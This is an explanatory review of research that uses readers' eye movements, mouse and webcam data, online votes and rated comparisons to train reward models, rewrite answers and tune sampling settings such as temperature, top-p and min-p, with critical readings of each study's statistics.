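### What eye movements record

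When people read, their eyes move along the line in jumps. The pause between two jumps is called a fixation, and readers take in the words during these pauses. Total reading time is all the time a reader spends fixating on a word, including later returns to it. Go-past time runs from the first fixation on a word until the eyes move past it to the right, including any time spent going back over earlier words.

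Suppose someone reading "The drug inhibits the enzyme" looks at "inhibits" for 250 milliseconds, goes back to "drug" for 200, looks at "inhibits" again for 150 and then moves on. The total reading time for "inhibits" is 400 milliseconds and its go-past time is 600. If the reader returns to "inhibits" after finishing the sentence, its total reading time rises but its go-past time stays the same.

A long reading time can mean that the reader is interested or that the text is hard to follow. Go-past time gives a partial clue, because readers often go back when a sentence confuses them, but they may also go back to check a claim that interests them. Rewarding long reading times alone could train a generator to write confusing sentences.

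### Reading times for preferred and rejected answers

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 readers in a laboratory. The texts came from OASST1, a public collection of chatbot conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. The researchers selected 360 prompts and, for each, the two answers that contrasted most.

Readers could skip a prompt if they did not know enough about the subject. For each prompt they kept, they looked at a cross on the screen so the researchers could correct the tracker's alignment, then read and rated one answer. They did the same for the other answer, then chose between the two. Each reader judged 30 prompts from a set of 45, and three readers shared each set.

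In a study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers, fixated on each word more often, and had longer first fixations. All three differences were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution, the rejected answer took longer per word in about 58% of pairs, so reading time would be a poor guide to which answer was chosen in any one pair.

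Readers may have spent less time per word on the preferred answers because the rejected ones were harder to read, or because the preferred answers contained more words. Readers skipped about half the words overall, and if they skimmed more in longer answers, their average time per word would fall even if they found both answers equally clear. Word length cannot explain the result, because the preferred answers had longer words, which usually take more time to read.

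The "preferred" and "rejected" labels came from the original OASST1 ratings, not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked, so someone who spent longer on a "rejected" answer may have liked it better. The differences were about as large in the 107 pairs that all three assigned readers had judged, but three readers per text is very few.

### Predicted gaze in a reward model

Eye trackers are expensive, and a reward model usually has to score text that nobody has read yet. GazeReward, an earlier system described in *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), avoided both problems by predicting gaze. It used two existing models to estimate how long people would look at each word of a chatbot's answer, then gave these estimates to a reward model along with the text.

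They tested the reward models on held-out pairs from OASST1 and from HelpSteer2, a collection of answers that people rated for helpfulness. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. The table shows the best result for each base model.

| Test data | Base model | Text only | With predicted gaze | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 6.0 |
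| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 4.3 |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% | 9.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% | 7.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% | 4.6 |

The paper reports gains of "over 10%", but these are relative to the starting accuracy. For example, the rise from 53.3% to 62.4% is a relative gain of 17%, or 9.1 percentage points. The best results also somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried up to six ways of adding gaze for each model. The test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of more than two percentage points. Still, nearly every version with gaze beat the text-only model, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

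These results do not show that recording readers' behaviour helps, because the program predicts gaze from the text alone and has no information about how anyone reacted to a particular answer. The predicted gaze probably helps by giving the reward model information about which words people tend to read slowly or find difficult, which the gaze models learned from other texts.

The later recordings suggest that such predictions miss part of what readers do. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran one of the same gaze models on the OASST-ETC answers. It predicted a smaller difference in total reading time than they had measured, and no significant difference in the number of fixations. They suggest training gaze models on data from people reading chatbot answers, since the existing models were trained on small collections of other texts.

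### Webcam and mouse data from conversations

Chang and colleagues recorded actual behaviour outside the laboratory. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 question-and-answer exchanges from 59 Mechanical Turk workers, who used their own computers and webcams. Each worker chose a Wikipedia topic, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds reading and asking. In 695 exchanges, the worker saw answers from two different language models side by side and said which was better. In the other 641, the worker saw only one answer.

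The website logged the mouse pointer's position and the worker's estimated gaze position about ten times a second. Webcam estimates are much less precise than those from a laboratory tracker, so workers had to calibrate the system and reach 70% accuracy before starting. The researchers also removed 24 of the 83 workers after checking their gaze data and written summaries of the conversations.

They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, to predict which of two answers a worker had preferred. Its inputs included how far the worker got through each answer, how long they spent on it, and how that time was spread over the text.

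Predictors given only the text did little better than guessing. The best-known kind, a language model trained on the workers' choices, was right about 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without that training was right 53% of the time. The answers came from capable models and rarely contained obvious errors, so the text gave little sign of which one a particular worker would like. Adding data on reading behaviour raised accuracy to 64%, or about 60 more correct predictions out of 695.

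Part of that gain may come from how the researchers selected the inputs. They picked the 50 most useful by training on all the data, including the pairs they later used for testing. Some inputs will have looked useful in those pairs only by chance, which inflates the accuracy. Without this selection, the random forest reached 61%, a gain of about five points, which is better supported than the gain of nine. Accuracy may also be lower for new users, because 27 people completed 80% of the tasks.

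Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. This seems to contradict the laboratory study, where rejected answers took longer, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues measured time per word rather than total time. Suppose someone reads a 200-word answer at 0.2 seconds per word and a 100-word answer at 0.3. They spend more total time on the longer answer (40 seconds versus 30) but less time per word. The tasks also differed, in that the laboratory readers had to rate each answer in turn, whereas the workers could abandon one answer and continue with the other.

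### Why the mouse helped most with long answers

Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Accuracy fell from 64% to 63% when Chang and colleagues removed gaze data, and to 61% when they removed mouse data instead. The advantage depended on answer length. Each answer appeared in its own text box, and workers had to move the pointer over the box and scroll to read all of a long answer. The pointer therefore showed which answer they were reading and roughly how far they had got. Short answers needed no scrolling, so the pointer could stay anywhere on the screen, and the random forest relied much more on gaze.

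The usefulness of mouse data depends on the device and the layout. A phone has no pointer, and most chatbots show one answer on a page that scrolls as a whole. Scrolling would still show how far someone had read, but not which of two answers held their attention.

Pointer movements may also have revealed some workers' choices directly, because workers had to move the pointer to the rating buttons below the answers. The researchers calculated some inputs without the estimated rating time, but they also made inputs covering the whole recording available to the predictor. If movement towards a button helped the predictor, it would be less accurate in ordinary use, where readers don't press rating buttons.

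### Training a generator on inferred preferences

To test whether better predictions lead to better text, Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, first to imitate the chatbot answers in the dataset and then with a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one. They used the predictor to choose the preferred answer in each pair.

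The language model GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to 300 test questions from 1 to 10. The last column of the table shows how much the average score rose between the imitation stage and the end of preference training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting choices | Rise in score (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text length | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and text length | 63% | 0.35 |
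| Gaze, mouse and text length | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The headline improvement, from 0.12 to 0.35, is 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by a language model. It comes from the predictor without gaze data, not the one that reached 64%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference is probably not due to chance, although 0.35 is the best of four results with behavioural data. The fourth result, which is not in the table, was 0.20 and came from a language model that read the answers along with the gaze and mouse measurements. Answers from mouse-based training were about 11% shorter than those from text-based training, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. The gain was largest on long answers, where mouse data is most informative.

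The workers' stated choices surprisingly did no better than the text-only predictor, even though those choices were what every predictor was meant to predict. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the predictors' confidence scores, which their training method uses to give more weight to a pair predicted with 90% confidence than to one predicted with 55%. Stated choices had no such scores, so the researchers used a different version of the method for them. The table therefore does not show that inferred preferences are better than stated ones. Stated choices might have done as well if workers had also been asked how strongly they preferred an answer.

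The most accurate predictor did not produce the best generator. The researchers suspect that it had learned noise from the webcam data. Developers should therefore test the generator itself, since a more accurate predictor may not improve it.

Mechanical Turk workers checked only one of the eight models, on 30 questions, with two workers judging each answer. After the model was trained on the 64% predictor, workers scored its new answer higher overall in 37% of judgments and lower in 15%. After text-only training, they scored it higher in 25% and lower in 32%. This supports the use of behavioural data, but the workers did not judge the mouse-based version that produced the 0.35.

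### The need for fresh behaviour

An ordinary reward model needs only text, so it can score thousands of new answers in a few minutes. The IFLLM predictor needs data on how someone read an answer, so it can't score answers that nobody has read. This didn't affect the experiment, because Chang and colleagues trained on answers that workers had already read. But preference training changes what the generator writes, and they acknowledge that each further round would require showing the new answers to users.

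A company with millions of daily users would collect this data through normal use of its product, but a small developer would have to recruit readers again each time, which removes much of the saving over asking them directly. The developer could instead train a text-only reward model to imitate the inferred preferences. That model would need far more than 695 pairs to have a chance of working, given how little could be inferred about preferences from the text here.

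Privacy is a more basic objection. The workers consented to tracking, and the researchers stored no video and removed the workers' IDs before releasing the data. A commercial web page needs permission to use a webcam, but it can log mouse movements without the user noticing. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent. Gaze and mouse records can also show what people struggled to read or kept returning to, which they might not choose to reveal if asked.

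### What people vote for

People vote on question-and-answer websites deliberately, but for their own reasons rather than at a researcher's request. These votes are public and plentiful, and collecting them is less intrusive than tracking readers. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu (a Chinese website), Quora and Reddit to find out whether popular answers actually have the features that language models add to make an answer popular.

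Raw vote counts would be misleading, because an answer to a famous question may get more votes than a better answer to an obscure one. Zhang and colleagues therefore ranked each answer only against others to the same question:

$$\ell(a) = \phi_q\big(\text{rank}_q(v(a))\big) \in \{0, 1, 2, 3\}$$

Here $v(a)$ is the number of votes for answer $a$, $\text{rank}_q$ is the answer's position among the answers to question $q$, and $\phi_q$ sorts the positions into four levels, where 3 is the most popular.

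Ranking answers within a question removes differences in traffic between questions, but answers to the same question can still differ in how much traffic they get. An early answer has longer to collect votes, a well-known author brings followers, and websites often show popular answers first, which brings them more votes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these effects and treat the levels as a measure of engagement, not preference. To isolate the influence of the text, a website would have to show answers in random order and hide their authors.

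The researchers chose 900 questions with a real answer at each level and asked four language models to write an answer aimed at each level. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four, scored every answer, including its own, for logic (such as evidence and depth of reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (such as readability and memorable phrasing). On a sample of 100 questions, its scores correlated with people's scores at 0.87 or higher.

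Every score for DeepSeek-V3.2's text rose with the target level, and the score for explicit reasoning rose most strongly. The table shows how strongly each score rose, averaged over subjective and objective questions.

| Property | Correlation with votes, real answers | Correlation with target level, DeepSeek answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Affect | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Expression | 0.21 | 0.50 |

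Zhang and colleagues call the emphasis on reasoning "logic overbinding" and conclude that real engagement depends more on affect and expression. The evidence for expression is fairly good, but the correlation for affect, 0.07, is close to zero. The negative correlation for logic is also weak, so it does not show that readers dislike reasoning. Part of the contrast between the columns was inevitable, because the model varied its answers to match four targets, while votes depend on many things besides the text.

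In a separate test, the researchers trained a program on the generated answers to predict the target level from the scores. It ranked other generated answers almost perfectly, but picked the most popular of four real answers only 25% of the time, the same as guessing. A program trained on real answers picked the right one 44% of the time. A developer who asks a language model to predict what will be popular online may therefore get consistent answers that have little to do with actual votes.

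### Rewriting answers to explain less

Zhang and colleagues used this finding to build a rewriting method called OMRA. A model first lists the claims, evidence, emotional appeals and rhetorical devices in a draft. OMRA then finds passages that over-explain the reasoning, such as numbered steps, causal explanations and formulaic transitions, and replaces them with blanks. A model fills the blanks with less explanation, keeping the draft's position and facts, and adding emotion or vivid wording only where the draft supports it. A final pass removes any remaining over-explanation.

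OMRA reduced the researchers' measure of the difference between generated and real answers by an average of 54%. This figure is partly circular, because the same scoring system measured the difference and determined which passages the program rewrote. A test with 100 university students, all regular users of discussion websites, is more independent. The students compared generated answers with real answers to the same questions and said which looked more like the work of a real user and which they would prefer to like or endorse. The table shows how often a majority chose the generated answer.

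| Generated answer | Pairs | Preferred (95% interval) | Judged more human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 134 | 60.4% (52.0–68.3%) | 6.7% |
| Written with a real answer as an example | 134 | 63.4% (55.0–71.1%) | 25.4% |
| Rewritten by OMRA | 132 | 67.4% (59.0–74.8%) | 31.1% |

Rewritten answers won 67.4% of the preference judgments, although the students thought the real answer was more likely to be human-written in about 69% of pairs. They evidently preferred some text that did not seem human to them. Zhang and colleagues note that guessing the author may have influenced the students' preferences, because both questions were on the same page.

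The benefit of rewriting itself is uncertain. Direct answers already won 60.4% of the time, and the 95% interval for the 7-point improvement runs from about −5 to 18 points. The students also never compared a rewritten answer with its own draft, the most direct test of whether rewriting helps.

The students preferred the direct answers to real ones, even though the direct answers had too much explicit reasoning by the standard of online votes. This also complicates the explanation. People may vote for a sharp remark while scrolling through a website but prefer a more thorough answer when a researcher asks them to compare two. A developer could therefore choose a different generator depending on whether they used votes or stated preferences, and neither measures which answer helped the reader more.

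The gap between engagement and benefit matters especially when a method removes explanations, because readers may need them to check whether an answer is right. Other language models rated 89% of the rewritten answers as factually consistent with their drafts and 7% as containing unsupported additions. Those error rates may be tolerable in film opinions, but not in medical advice. Zhang and colleagues present OMRA as an experiment rather than a tool for maximising engagement, and say that live use would need safeguards against manipulating users.

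## Setting the sampling method from readers' judgments

A developer who knows what readers prefer can sometimes change the sampling method instead of retraining the model or rewriting its answers. This is cheaper and easy to undo. But because the model's probabilities stay the same, no sampling method will reliably produce a good sentence that has a near-zero probability under the model.

### How the methods choose a word

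The model gives each candidate token a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how much the differences between scores matter:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose only three words can come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities, with rounding, are:

| Temperature | Word with score 2 | Word with score 1 | Word with score 0 |
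|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, so here it picks the first word at any temperature. Because it considers only the next token, it can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the best continuation of the first word has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of the second has probability 0.9. The two sequences then have probabilities of 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.20 and 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.22, so greedy choice misses the more probable one. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step and returning the most probable complete text it finds.

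The other methods remove unlikely tokens, which is called truncation, and then draw at random from the rest. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the highest, until their total reaches $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one. At temperature 1, top-p 0.9 keeps the first two words in the example, because the first has a probability of only 0.67 and adding the second brings the total to 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91. Min-p 0.2 requires a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13, so it keeps the same two words. The program then rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27.

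The two rules can differ at other temperatures. At 0.5, top-p still keeps two words, but min-p keeps only the first, because the second word's probability of 0.12 is below the new minimum of 0.17. At 2, both rules keep all three words if the program applies temperature first. If it truncates first, it removes the third word before applying temperature, and the other two get probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) notes that llama.cpp, a program for running open models, truncates first by default. The same settings can therefore produce different text in different software.

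Truncation matters because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any given point. If the unsuitable tokens together have a 2% chance at each step, a 200-token text will contain four of them on average, and the model must continue from each one as if it belonged there. A fixed $k$ is a crude solution because the number of suitable tokens varies. Hundreds of nouns would fit after "She took out her", but almost nothing except "America" fits after "the United States of". Top-p and min-p adjust the number of candidates to the context.

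### Why the most probable text is often not the best

Experiments from 2019 to 2022 found that the most probable text was often not the best. The models in these experiments are now old, and most had learned only to imitate text.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages. With greedy decoding, 74% of the texts ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times. The figure was 29% for beam search and 0.3% for human writing. The loops continued because each repetition raised the probability that the model would repeat the phrase again. Sampling from the full distribution avoided loops but often produced incoherent text.

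The researchers then had 20 readers judge how typical each text was, for 200 texts from each of six settings. To check diversity as well, they had a program try to tell human from generated text using only these judgments and the probability the model gave each text. The resulting score is near 1 if the program could not tell them apart and near 0 if it almost always could.

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
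| Top-p 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Top-k 640 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Full distribution, temperature 1 | 0.67 |
| Top-k 40 | 0.19 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 0.08 |

Holtzman and colleagues' paper made top-p popular, but the value of $k$ made far more difference than the choice between top-k and top-p. Truncated methods at first scored close to 0 even though readers favoured them, so they adjusted the scores by mixing 10% of the full distribution back in. Readers did not judge any greedy or beam-search texts in this test, so the paper's evidence against those methods comes from automatic measures such as repetition.

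In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to rate the quality of 100 texts that covered a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. For a 30-token text, that turning point is an average probability of about 14% per token, though its exact location is uncertain with only 100 texts. Very improbable texts tended to be nonsense, and very probable ones tended to repeat themselves or the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of random draws were more probable than the turning point, so the trap mainly affects methods that search for probable text.

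In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation that a biased coin can illustrate. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that a real series of tosses will almost certainly be one of them. The researchers argue that natural writing similarly mixes predictable and surprising words.

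They measured the information in a text $y$ as $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability the model gives it. The average over texts drawn from the model is the model's entropy, and they predicted that human-seeming text would have close to this much information. Five readers rated each of 200 examples per sampling method, for both stories and summaries. The human-written text and the three best-rated generated texts for each prompt fell within one standard deviation of the entropy significantly more often than random draws did. Badly rated texts tended to be too predictable. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the unpredictable side of this range, so the study hardly tested whether readers dislike text that is too surprising.

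### Quality against diversity

Zhang and colleagues also compared sampling methods, on the principle that a developer usually wants both quality and diversity. They express the goal as

$$G = Q + \lambda H$$

where $Q$ is the average quality rating, $H$ is the entropy of the generated text, which serves as a measure of diversity, and $\lambda$ is how much diversity is worth for the task. A translator may set $\lambda$ near 0, while a chatbot that says "I don't know" in every conversation shows why it sometimes needs to be higher.

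The experiment used 48 openings of 20 words each, which GPT-2 continued for 30 tokens. The researchers tested five settings for each of four sampling methods and collected more than 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 texts. Workers had to pass a short exam to take part, and about a quarter of the 550 who tried did so. Before the main study, the researchers gave the same 150 tasks to one group at midnight and another at noon, and the results were consistent. Individual readers still agreed only slightly, with a kappa of about 0.20.

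Ratings generally rose as diversity fell. Temperature, top-k and top-p received similar ratings at high diversity. At low diversity, top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature alone. The fourth method, which the researchers had designed to favour probable whole texts, did worst. Comparing methods at one setting each can be misleading, because the less diverse setting tends to get higher quality ratings. The continuations were too short to show whether a longer story would stay coherent.

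Studies may recommend different settings partly because they balance the two goals differently. In *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020), crowd workers rated GPT-2 stories generated with seven top-p values and rated those at 0.7 highest. They rated stories individually, whereas the score that favoured top-p 0.95 in the earlier study also rewarded diversity.

### Translation, summaries and stories

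Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) compared the methods across five tasks in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*. The table shows part of their results. Readers rated summaries and chat replies from 0 to 7, and the researchers scored translations with BLEU. The last column shows how often a story ended in a loop.

| Method | Summaries | Chat replies | German–English translation (BLEU) | Stories ending in a loop |
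|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 3.67 | 4.66 | 40.1 | 98% |
| Beam search, five texts kept | 5.24 | 4.50 | 41.0 | 91% |
| Top-k 30 | 4.28 | 4.23 | 27.6 | 0.5% |
| Top-p 0.85 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 29.4 | 5.7% |
| Full distribution | 1.83 | 3.33 | 17.4 | 0.1% |

Beam search did best on summaries and translations, but for almost every story prompt, readers ranked even the best greedy or beam-search text below all the randomly drawn ones. A likely reason is that a sentence has few correct translations, while a story can continue well in thousands of ways. If the model gives the correct translations most of the probability, random draws mainly add errors. In a story, the most probable continuation is often a cliché or a repetition of what came before.

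The evidence on translation is weaker because no readers judged the translations. Searching harder for the most probable translation does not always help. Wiher and colleagues cite earlier work in which that translation was often empty. Their study and the one by Meister and colleagues share three researchers and much of their design, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Models trained on preferences

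Most current chatbots have had further training on instructions and preferences, which narrows their distributions. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, the number of equally likely choices that would give the same uncertainty. The three-word example has a branching factor of 2.3 at temperature 1 and 1.6 at temperature 0.5. In the Llama models studied, further training cut the factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

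When so few words are plausible, the sampling method should matter less, and for large trained models it did. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed top-p truncation on science and mathematics questions. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.9% for the trained Llama-3-70B model and from 78.0% to 63.5% for its base version. They write that trained models typically change by less than 10%, but the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

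La Rosa tested 13 instruction-trained models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six fragile models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the other seven, which were more stable, lost at most 10. The lost accuracy came from texts that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer. At 1.3, every truncation method helped the fragile models on which La Rosa tried them. At 0.7 and 1.0, no method helped the six stable models in the comparison, although with 50 questions per task the study could have missed a gain of up to nine points. Most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0, so for many models the choice of truncation method may make little difference in ordinary use. In the dispute over min-p, too, the method's clearest advantage appeared at high temperatures.

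Scores on open-ended questions also depend on the model generating the answers. In *Beyond Truncation* (2026), language models judged answers to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench. With top-p, one generator scored between 8.5 and 8.8 at all three temperatures, while another ranged from 5.8 down to 2.4. With min-p, the weaker generator's lowest score was 4.6.

There is less evidence from readers. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Three people ranked the answers to 150 prompts by creativity. At 1.5, the number of tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability rose from about 1 to about 131, and the text often became incoherent. A high temperature can therefore make text incoherent even when the model's original distribution is narrow. The study does not show how readers' judgments change between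 0.8 and 1.5, where a developer who wants more variety would need to search.

Changing the sampling method may not restore the diversity that preference training removes. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that all ten answers from Qwen3-14B-Instruct were closely similar for 28.5% of questions at temperature 1, 30.0% at temperature 0.7 and 33.5% with top-p 0.9. The paper concludes that changing the sampling method cannot undo this loss, but the two changes it tested both make text less random. It did not test a temperature above 1, the obvious way to get more variety.

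These results suggest that the older findings still describe the risks at each extreme, but that exact settings such as top-p 0.95 do not carry over. Developers need to find the usable range for their own model.

### Running a tuning study

The developer first defines the task, including the model, the prompt format and the number of outputs each user will see. Diversity between outputs matters little if the tool drafts one email, but a tool that offers five story openings needs it.

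The next step is to choose the grid, the list of settings to compare. Temperatures from 0.6 to 1.3 are a sensible start because they include the usual defaults and go high enough that some models break down. Each method should get the same number of settings, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and cover a similar range of diversity. Very strict values, such as the top-p of 0.1 in the first min-p study, make the comparison unfair.

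Readers then judge every setting on the same prompts, rating individual texts for quality and sets of texts for diversity in separate questions. Such studies can be inexpensive. In *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, five workers rated each of 700 stories, one for each combination of 100 prompts and seven top-p values. That study and another of the same size cost $1,440 in total.

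The developer can now plot quality against diversity. Suppose a study of story openings gives these invented results:

| Setting | Quality (1–7) | Diversity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Temperature 1.3, top-p 0.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The developer can drop the third setting because temperature 1.0 alone is better on both measures. Temperature 1.3 without truncation gains only 0.1 points of diversity over the truncated version and loses one point of quality. The choice among the others depends on $\lambda$, here the number of quality points the developer would give up for one point of diversity. Temperature 0.7 has the highest total (5.62) at $\lambda = 0.1$, and temperature 1.3 with top-p 0.9 has the highest (6.75) at $\lambda = 0.5$. The developer should choose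 $\lambda$ before seeing the results.

The last step is to compare the chosen setting with the current one, using new prompts and readers, because the winning score in a grid is usually partly luck. If the chosen setting isn't clearly better, the developer can keep the current one.

### Thinning the grid with automatic metrics

Readers do not need to see every setting, because simple programs can find the ones that produce broken text. These programs can count outputs that end in a loop, reach the length limit or lack a required format. La Rosa found that changes in how often outputs reached the limit or lacked the format separated fragile models from stable ones, without any answer key. The change in a rate matters more than its level. Two models reached the length limit on 29% and 47% of multiple-choice questions even at temperature 0.7, probably because their answers were long. In a sample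 of Llama-3.1-8B's cut-off answers, a language model judged all those from temperature 0.7 coherent and all those from 1.3 degenerate.

Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, is a less safe guide. Choosing the setting with the lowest perplexity would favour greedy choice and its repetitive loops, which scored 1.5 in the GPT-2 experiment, compared with 12.4 for human text. Matching the human value is not enough either, because Holtzman and colleagues found that temperature and top-k sampling could match it and still produce incoherent text. Counts of different words and phrases have the opposite bias and would favour gibberish, which is highly varied.

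Metrics that compare text with a reference can also be misleading. Wiher and colleagues tested a method that draws about 30 texts and picks the one most similar to the rest. For chat replies, its ROUGE score was 8.5, close to beam search's 8.8, but readers rated its replies 3.8 and beam search's 4.5. Choosing by similarity probably helps a text match the reference without making it a better reply.

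A metric can correlate fairly well with readers' rankings and still have the same weakness. In *Before and After Temperature*, four standard metrics reached correlations of at most about 0.76 with readers' rankings of the three temperatures. If readers always ranked the text from 1.5 last, a metric that identified that text and guessed the order of the other two would average 0.75. A developer could use such a metric to rule out 1.5, but would still need readers to choose between 0.3 and 0.8.

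## Training models on readers' judgments

Tuning a sampling method takes a few thousand judgments because readers only compare a handful of settings, but training a model takes many more. Stiennon and colleagues had their summariser write about a million summaries during training, and each one needed a score. Readers can't score that many, so developers train a program to predict readers' judgments and use its predictions instead.

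### Predicting ratings from a small study

Pham and colleagues tried this with their German ratings. The original sets contain 91 summaries and 106 translations, each with average ratings from 10 to 20 readers on four dimensions.

The researchers built three kinds of predictor. The first was an existing German language model with a new final layer that outputs ratings. The second used only countable linguistic features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the share of verbs in the past tense. They computed 121 features for each text and kept the 20 that together predicted the ratings best. The third combined those 20 features with the language model's internal representation of the text.

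They split each set into seven parts. They trained on five, used the sixth to decide when to stop training, and tested on the seventh, rotating until every part had served as the test set. The table shows the root mean squared error in points on the 0–6 scale, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Predictor | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.84 | 0.97 |
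| 20 linguistic features | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Better of two hybrids | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The features alone came close to the language model. The hybrids did slightly better than either, but the hybrid's lead for summaries was less than 0.02, which is weak evidence of a real improvement. With 91 texts, an error of 0.84 is uncertain by about 0.06, and the researchers had chosen the best of several models and selection methods on the same data.

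A stricter test used 77 new summaries and 76 new translations, about half of them written by large language models. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictor explains. A value of 0 means the predictor does no better than giving every text the average rating, and a negative value means it does worse.

| New texts | Error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, four dimensions | 0.92 | 0.40 |
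| Summaries, overall quality | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Translations, four dimensions | 1.58 | −0.32 |
| Translations, overall quality | 1.18 | 0.34 |

An $R^2$ of 0.44 implies a correlation with readers' ratings of roughly 0.66 or more, which is respectable for so little data. Predictions failed for the dimensions of translations. The error had already risen from 0.97 to 1.48 when Pham and colleagues added 77 translations by large language models to the original set, perhaps because the newer translations had few obvious errors. A difference between the two rounds of data collection could also explain the increase.

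About a hundred rated texts are therefore enough to show that ratings are partly predictable and to build a rough filter for bad text, but not to train a generator. Suppose readers rate two summaries half a point apart, and the predictor makes independent errors of 0.96 on each. It will rank them correctly only about 64% of the time. A generator would also soon write text unlike any of the 91 examples. The feature-based predictor would be especially easy to exploit, because a feature can correlate with good ratings without causing them. If good summaries happen to contain more past-tense verbs, a generator could raise its score by changing tenses.

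### Reward models

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, not single ratings. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that already wrote summaries and added a layer that outputs one number, the reward. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected summary $y_l$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

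This is the Bradley–Terry model with a network supplying the scores. If the reward is 1.2 for the preferred summary and 0.4 for the other, the predicted probability of the reader's choice is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and the loss is 0.37. If the reader had chosen the other summary, the loss would be 1.17, and training would push the two rewards closer together.

The researchers hired readers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Before seeing a post, readers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

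Most comparisons had one reader each. Taking the majority judgment of three readers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team chose to collect more comparisons rather than more judgments of each one. Dropping low-confidence answers, or readers who agreed less with the researchers, didn't improve the reward model's accuracy, probably because random mistakes largely cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs.

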